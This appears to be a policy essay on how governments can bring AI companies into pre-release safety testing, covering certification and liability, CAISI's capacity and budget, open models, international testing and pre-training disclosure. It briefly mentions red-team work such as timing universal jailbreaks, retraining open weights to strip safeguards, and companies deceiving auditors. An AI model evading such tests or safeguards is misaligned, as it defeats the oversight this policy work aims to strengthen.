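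The danger is that a certificate would set a fixed test. The standard of reasonable care in negligence cases changes as people learn about new dangers and better precautions, but a company with immunity needs to do only what the certificate requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder's model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. An extra safeguard would cost $20 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. Society would gain if Alder bought the safeguard, but whether Alder itself would gain depends on the law.

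| Alder's legal position | Expected damages that the safeguard saves Alder | Does Alder buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm it causes | $50 million | Yes |
| Pays for only a quarter of the harm | $12.5 million | No |
| Immune, and the certificate doesn't require the safeguard | Nothing | No |
| Immune only with the safeguard, and otherwise pays a quarter | $25 million | Yes |

The third row shows the critics' case. Once Alder has its certificate, it has no legal reason to buy a safeguard that the certifier hasn't thought of. The fourth row shows the best case for immunity. Lawsuits are an imperfect threat, because victims may be unable to prove what went wrong and a bankrupt company can't pay them. If liability is weak, a good certificate can make a company more careful than lawsuits would. The argument therefore depends on whether certifiers would notice new dangers sooner than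 companies facing lawsuits would.

Certification may be less reliable for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software and users' behaviour change. Certifiers that compete for customers might be lenient to attract them. Nobody yet knows how to rule out serious deception by the company being audited, and the most rigorous levels of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes aren't technically feasible yet.

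In American law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends partly on how thoroughly the government reviewed the device. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's most thorough review, although they can still sue a manufacturer that broke the agency's rules. In 1996 the court had allowed a lawsuit over a device that had gone through a quicker review, noting that the thorough review took an average of 1,200 hours and the quick one only 20. An AI certificate based on a few days of tests would be much more like the quick review.

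Several conditional versions keep part of the incentive and reduce the danger:

- **A defence that victims can overcome.** The certificate would count as evidence of reasonable care, but a victim could still win by showing that the company knew of a danger and ignored it. Ohio has had a related rule since 2018. A company can defend itself against some lawsuits over stolen data if its security programme follows a recognised standard, and it has to keep up when the standard changes.
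- **A cap backed by insurance.** Since 2002 the Department of Homeland Security has been able to approve anti-terrorism products. If an approved product fails in an attack, the seller's liability is limited to the insurance that the department made it carry. Victims may not recover everything, but there is money to pay them.
- **Protection for some claims only.** Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that certified developers should be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. They would remain liable for harm that the models caused in other ways.
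- **Protection that lapses.** A company would lose it by lying to the certifier, hiding an incident or changing the model substantially without a new review.

The first and last of these work well together. Alder's certificate would give it a real advantage in court, but the company would still have a reason to buy the extra safeguard once it knew about the risk. This combination offers less certainty, so fewer companies might join. That seems an acceptable drawback, because a company that will cooperate only if nobody can sue it is asking the public to take over most of its risk.

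A liability cap is easier to justify for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Trout and colleagues think such risks may need special liability rules, some government support and a mutual insurer for developers. OpenAI, which would benefit from immunity, still says federal law should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

### Rewarding results

| Incentive | Do only participants get it? | Main cost to the public | Easiest way to game it | Where governments have tried it |
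|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for reported faults | Yes | Lost fines and deterrence | Report trivial faults, hide serious ones | US pollution law, aviation |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Less public knowledge | Submit embarrassing records to bury them | US infrastructure and cybersecurity law |
| Easier legal compliance | Yes | Staff to check what companies declare | Sign, then set lenient limits | EU code of practice |
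| Override of state laws | Not usually | Loss of state protections | Get the override before accepting duties | Federally chartered banks |
| Purchasing preference | Yes | Higher prices, fewer small sellers | Good paperwork, or a special version for the government | FedRAMP |
| Help in kind | Mostly | Specialists' time | Take the help and change nothing | NNSA's work with Anthropic |
| Immunity for certified companies | Yes | Victims may go unpaid | Choose a lenient certifier | Medical devices, anti-terrorism products |

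Any of these incentives can reward a company just for taking part. The September accord, for example, now has a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan noted, none for finishing the audits. If the government gave a purchasing preference to every company that had hired an auditor, it would reward companies even if their audits were never finished and their models were no safer. A preference based on a questionnaire, or an override of state laws in return for a pledge, would have the same fault.

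A safe harbour works better when combined with government testing. The company's protection would start when it reported a fault but become permanent only after testers confirmed the repair. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to fix the configuration problem quickly when it kept the UK institute from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

Purchasing preference can also reward results if the authorisation depends on tests of the version that customers use, and if officials suspend the authorisation when the company fails to correct a serious fault. The EU could do something similar with its code by examining a few randomly chosen signatories in depth each year. With 36 people, the Commission couldn't examine every signatory, but companies wouldn't know which of them would be examined next. An examined company would keep the lighter supervision if its claims proved accurate.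 Otherwise, it would have to prove its compliance through the longer process.

If officials gave the best terms to companies with the fewest reported faults, companies would have a reason to stop looking for faults. It would be better to base the terms on how quickly a company fixes serious faults and how often outside testers find faults it missed.

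## Extending cooperation to more companies, agencies and countries

Better incentives would bring in more companies, but each new company would need testers' time, secure computers and officials to work with. Cooperation can also extend to more agencies, countries or hazards. Adding agencies means more arrangements to negotiate. Adding countries is harder because the secrecy rules of the country where a model was built limit what can be shared with foreign governments. New hazards are difficult to cover because a dangerous question about biology or hacking can look just like an ordinary one.

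### Separate agreements or a hub

Suppose six companies each want to work with the same eight agencies. If every company signs with every agency, they need 6 × 8 = 48 agreements. If each company and agency instead signs one agreement with a central hub, they need 6 + 8 = 14. The gap widens as more join, since a seventh company would need eight more agreements without the hub but only one with it.

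CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a hub for this cooperation. Companies sign agreements with it, and it works with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce began in November 2024 with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

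A hub can cause delays because every company waits in the same queue, and releases tend to bunch together. *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, from the independent testing company Vals AI, shows evaluations of new models from Anthropic and Google posted two days apart in late September 2026. If three companies submitted models on the same day and CAISI could test only one at a time, for two weeks each, the third would wait four weeks, which is nearly all of a 30-day review.

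Problems at CAISI also affect everyone who depends on it. ABC News reported that Collin Burns's successor as director of CAISI resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. An order to this one small office could cut off the country's main source of public test results.

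A third worry is that someone who broke into the hub, CAISI, might learn about flaws in models from all five companies that have agreements with it, rather than from just one company. CAISI could reduce this risk by testing on the companies' own computers where possible and storing each company's results separately.

Officials can also ignore a hub. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed GPT-5.6. The federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the think tank IFP. A hub means fewer agreements to negotiate, but it doesn't ensure that the right agency sees a model or that anyone acts on the results.

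A good compromise would be for the hub to handle the contracts and for specialist agencies to do the specialised work. A company would agree terms on secrecy and access once, with CAISI, and NNSA or the NSA could then work directly with its engineers under those terms. The companies and agencies would still need only 14 agreements. A second office with authority to take over would protect them if the hub lost its staff or director.

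### How many models can CAISI test?

In the 20 months after its first agreements, CAISI completed some 40 evaluations, which is roughly two a month, or 24 a year.

Demand is harder to estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.6 in the summer, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a pace of about five major models a year. The table assumes that every company releases models at that pace, which is probably too high for some and too low for others.

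| Companies taking part | Evaluations of each model | Evaluations needed a year | Compared with CAISI's past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One | 25 | About the same |
| 5 | Two, the second to check repairs | 50 | Twice |
| 10 | One | 50 | Twice |
| 10 | Two | 100 | Four times |

CAISI therefore has barely enough capacity to examine each major model from its current partners once. It would need more to also confirm that problems had been fixed, or to double the number of companies. The estimate is rough because CAISI has not said how much work counts as an evaluation. Its pace has probably increased since 2024, but it also spends some time on Chinese models whose developers have no agreement with it.

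The number of evaluations also doesn't measure their depth, so an agency could double its output by running shallower tests and learn less than before. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

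CAISI has little money for deeper ones. Congress gave it $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so that budget would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing. CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $89 million), which is about six times CAISI's budget with the loan and nearly nine times without it. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

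| Proposal for CAISI | Annual funding |
|---|---|
| Bill that the House science committee approved in 2026 | $20 million |
| IFP's minimal version, with basic tests and little work with industry or other countries | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's version that could do everything the administration has asked of CAISI | $84 million |
| Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million |

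IFP estimates that in the $84 million version, running evaluations and monitoring new models alone would cost $13.7 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's present budget. Even $84 million may be too little, because IFP assumes tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but the two Astra models have already beaten Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest cyber range.

Money won't solve the problem immediately, because the people CAISI needs can earn far more elsewhere. Haven noted in 2024 that leading AI researchers in industry could make nearly $1 million a year, while IFP's estimate is based on a typical salary of $195,200. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has suggested recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty". That would add staff, but testers who expect to return to an AI company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

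### Small developers and open models

CAISI's agreements leave out some important developers. The top six models in Vals AI's ranking in early October 2026 came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Xiaomi and SpaceXAI. Neither Meta nor China's Xiaomi has an announced testing agreement with CAISI.

Fixed costs make cooperation more expensive for smaller companies relative to their revenue. A developer of any size needs lawyers to negotiate terms, a secure way to give testers access, and engineers to answer the testers' questions. If this costs $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of it on cooperation, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 10%.

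Classified tests add another obstacle. US security clearances generally go only to citizens with a government sponsor, and can take many months. A start-up with four safety engineers, three of them foreign, might have only one person who could apply. It could then receive a warning that its model was dangerous without anyone on staff being allowed to know why.

Most small developers don't need the full process, since few of their models are near the frontier. They could run a free screening test themselves and go to CAISI only if a model did unusually well. The UK institute's testing software, Inspect, would suit this screening because anyone can use it. For the few models that need more testing, cleared specialists at a national laboratory could serve several small companies. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund outside evaluators, and the funding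 would matter most to developers that can't pay for evaluators themselves.

Open models pose a different problem because their developers can't repair every copy after release. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for all users at once, but once a model's weights are published, people can keep their copies and retrain them to remove safeguards. Testing after release can still warn hospitals or banks about risks they may soon face. According to NIST, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open model in June 2026. CAISI didn't need an agreement with Z.ai to do this, but nobody could have recalled the model, whatever the assessment found.

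Testers therefore need access to an open model before its release, and they need to attack it in the ways that people who download it could. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on a safeguard for open models that work with proteins: removing dangerous material from the training data. It found that the safeguard was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further. Testers would have missed that weakness if they had only asked the model questions.

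One practical arrangement would be a staged release, in which the developer would offer the model through its own service for a month while testers tried to retrain a copy, then publish the weights. Some developers would object that a month is a long time in AI, and officials can currently offer them little in return because the early-access framework excludes open models. Publicly funded testing and a promise of a quick answer would make the arrangement more attractive.

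Chinese developers may decline any such offer from Washington. But the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so governments that test American closed models also get some warning of the capabilities anyone will soon be able to download.

### Joint tests and shared results

Other countries could supply some of the missing capacity. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts institutes like Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan. If all eleven countries tested every major model from scratch, companies would have to answer the same questions eleven times.

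Institutes can avoid this by testing together, as the American and British ones did with OpenAI's o1. In November 2024 they and Singapore's institute also led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was convenient because the model was open and nobody had to negotiate access. For closed models, Haven suggested a common secure interface through which several companies could give access to several institutes. This would save engineering work, but the interface would need strong protection because a flaw could expose every connected model.

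Reusing another institute's results would save more time than joint testing, but it requires detailed records. An institute in Tokyo could rely on a British test only if it knew which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, what tools the model had and how much computing power the test took. Shared software makes such records easier to compare, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, dariocava and colleagues, September 2026) describes a British project with similar aims. Institutes can't reuse results they never see, so CAISI's silence does harm in other countries as well as in the United States.

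Secrecy is a harder obstacle to extending cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure first that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

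The administration soon reversed its position, and by 11 October developers could again share models with Britain without upsetting it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can't take its privileged access for granted.

The American concern was partly reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, officials will want to repair them before more people get the model. But making the UK institute wait would delay the discovery of faults in the model itself, which the institute seems to be good at finding. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies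 didn't publish. Still, the two governments would lose less time if they tested at the same time and agreed beforehand to keep certain American systems out of the British tests.

Institutes could also share test results at different levels of detail. Every institute in the network might learn that a model can help with a certain kind of attack, while only close allies would learn how the testers established this. Instructions for repeating the attack could stay with the developer and the agencies that defend against it.

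### Chips as a reason to take part

Countries without a leading AI company have little to bargain with, and some may see no reason to build a testing institute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes offering them access to advanced AI chips as an incentive to build one.

His plan borrows from nuclear policy. The national institutes would gradually develop into an international agency that set safety rules and checked whether countries enforced them. A separate agreement would then allow only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. To make this enforceable, governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a register. Random audits would check that chips were where their owners had reported, and chips made later might have built-in security features.

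The offer could be powerful because few companies can make these chips, so a country that refused the terms would have trouble buying elsewhere. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, according to Belfield, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59.

That same lack of alternatives makes it doubtful whether the scheme would be voluntary. Supplier countries could offer faster export licences or extra chips to countries that joined, which would leave those that declined no worse off than before. But cutting off a country that already buys chips freely would punish it for refusing. Belfield's domestic version goes further, since only developers that accepted oversight could gather enough chips to train a frontier model, which would effectively make it a compulsory licence.

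There are also practical doubts about the plan. Belfield acknowledges that it is much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduce the need for huge concentrations of chips. China has strong reasons to make its own chips and would probably try harder under such an agreement. The countries that control the supply would also need to apply the rules to friends and rivals alike, and the September dispute over British access gives reason to doubt that Washington would. A modest trial offering faster licences to countries that run a competent institute and share its results would test the idea without threatening anyone's existing supply.

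### From nuclear weapons to biology, chemistry and hacking

For the nuclear classifier, specialists listed warning signs and a company turned them into software. The same procedure could work for other hazards, but the conditions that made it fairly easy in the nuclear case are less common elsewhere. The comparison below is approximate.

| What helped in the nuclear case | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
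|---|---|---|---|
| One agency had most of the knowledge | No, several agencies and many universities share it | Partly | No, private firms have much of it |
| The most dangerous knowledge was secret | Often published | Often published | Methods are mostly public, new flaws are not |
| Few ordinary users raised the subject | No | No | No, programmers raise it constantly |
| Experts could usually recognise harmful requests | Sometimes | Often not without knowing the purpose | Rarely from the request alone |

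The best recent evidence comes from DualChem, a chemistry test and the first product of a partnership that CAISI and the company Scale AI announced in February 2025. They published it 20 months later. Its 600 questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

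The result suggests that developers can't rely on the model to weigh the risk. An outside list of warning signs would help, but it would have to cover whole conversations, because a single question about making a compound reveals little about why someone is asking. The result doesn't show that these models could help a beginner make a chemical weapon, since answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory.

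False alarms would also be a bigger problem for hacking. If people have 50 million conversations about software security, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 50,000 false alarms, many of them about defenders doing their jobs. It makes more sense to check who the user is, as OpenAI does with customers who want broader access, and to use the classifier only on users who haven't been vetted.

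Biology needs expertise from more institutions, and Britain is building a national AI Biosecurity Lab to bring some of it together. The government has promised £100 million for the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources between them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The companies' resources would give the lab far more than the state alone has offered, but could also leave it dependent on two companies whose models it might need to criticise. The government could reduce this risk by fixing their contributions for several years, so that neither could withdraw its share after an unwelcome finding.

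Agencies that work on different hazards would also benefit from a shared way of measuring danger. CAISI's draft guidance on "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI, is a start. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

### What to disclose before and during training

Most of these arrangements begin when a model is nearly finished, which gives testers little time to prepare. When Britain first won promises of early access in 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that companies should also send the government reports before and during training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, later worked out which details could be public and which only a government should see. A schedule based on both proposals might look like this:

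| When | To the government's testing body | To others |
|---|---|---|
| A month before training | Planned dates, computing power, kinds of data, expected abilities and plans for testing | Cybersecurity agency: location and protection of the computers. Public: whether the company considers its security adequate |
| During training | Regular updates, and any dangerous ability that appears earlier than expected | Cybersecurity agency: attempts to steal or tamper with the model |
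| A month before release | Full test results and access to the model | Operators of critical systems: warnings they need to protect themselves |
| After release | New incidents and faults | Public: a summary of the tests, and how the model compared with the forecast |

Officials can check some of these figures against each other. The computing power that goes into a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the time they run. Suppose Alder uses 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed:

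100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

If Alder had reported only 10²⁵, officials would know to ask about the difference. They could also ask why a company expected modest abilities from a run much larger than its last one. Forecasts of particular abilities will often be wrong, especially as companies do more of their training by trial and error after the main run. Officials therefore have reason to ask for updates and not to treat a missed forecast as evidence of dishonesty.

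The burden of reporting should be small, because a company planning such an expensive run already has nearly all this information. Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, since rivals could use the reported dates and computing power to guess when a model will appear and how good it will be. Belfield thinks telling a government, instead of a select group of competitors, should avoid problems with competition law. The reports would still be a tempting target for spies, so no single office should hold both the plans for a model and the details of how its computers are protected.

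To avoid discouraging companies from looking for dangers, Mulani and Whittlestone suggest promising them that officials will use their reports only for agreed purposes, and perhaps protecting them from some liability. They also want companies to report to a single body, so that several departments don't demand the same information. They thought a policy manager and two experts could run a British trial. That team now looks too small for the number of models, but the estimate shows that a government could start without a large agency.

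### Measuring success without counting signatories

The number of companies that have signed an agreement is a poor guide to its effect, though governments like to announce it. Suppose companies around the world release 40 frontier models in a year. If a scheme has six members and outsiders test 10 of their models before release, it covers 25% of the year's frontier models. A rival scheme with four members covers 45% if outsiders test 18 of theirs.

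Coverage should therefore be the first measure, provided that the total includes models from companies that never signed. Other measures would show whether the testing achieved anything:

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Days that testers had with the version the company released | Testers may have had time but too little access |
| Share of serious faults that the company repaired and testers confirmed | Companies may argue that a fault isn't serious |
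| Serious faults that testers found and the company had missed | A low number may mean a safe model or weak testers |
| Time between finding a danger and warning others at risk | Companies may record the discovery late |
| Expert time needed to defeat the safeguards | Depends on the experts' skill and tools |
| Tests that other institutes reused instead of repeating | Institutes may reuse poor tests to save money |

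The UK institute has already published a figure for how long its expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. This is a better sign of progress than another signature on an agreement, although the institute could still break every system it tested, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported. The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cooperation, because companies would have strengthened their safeguards to some extent anyway.

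To estimate that share, testers could record how long a model's safeguards hold against an attack, report the faults, and have a new team of similar skill repeat the attack after the repairs. CAISI and the UK institute could publish the combined results once a year without naming companies or describing attacks. They would need to begin before new companies join, or nobody will know how those companies' models would have done without help.
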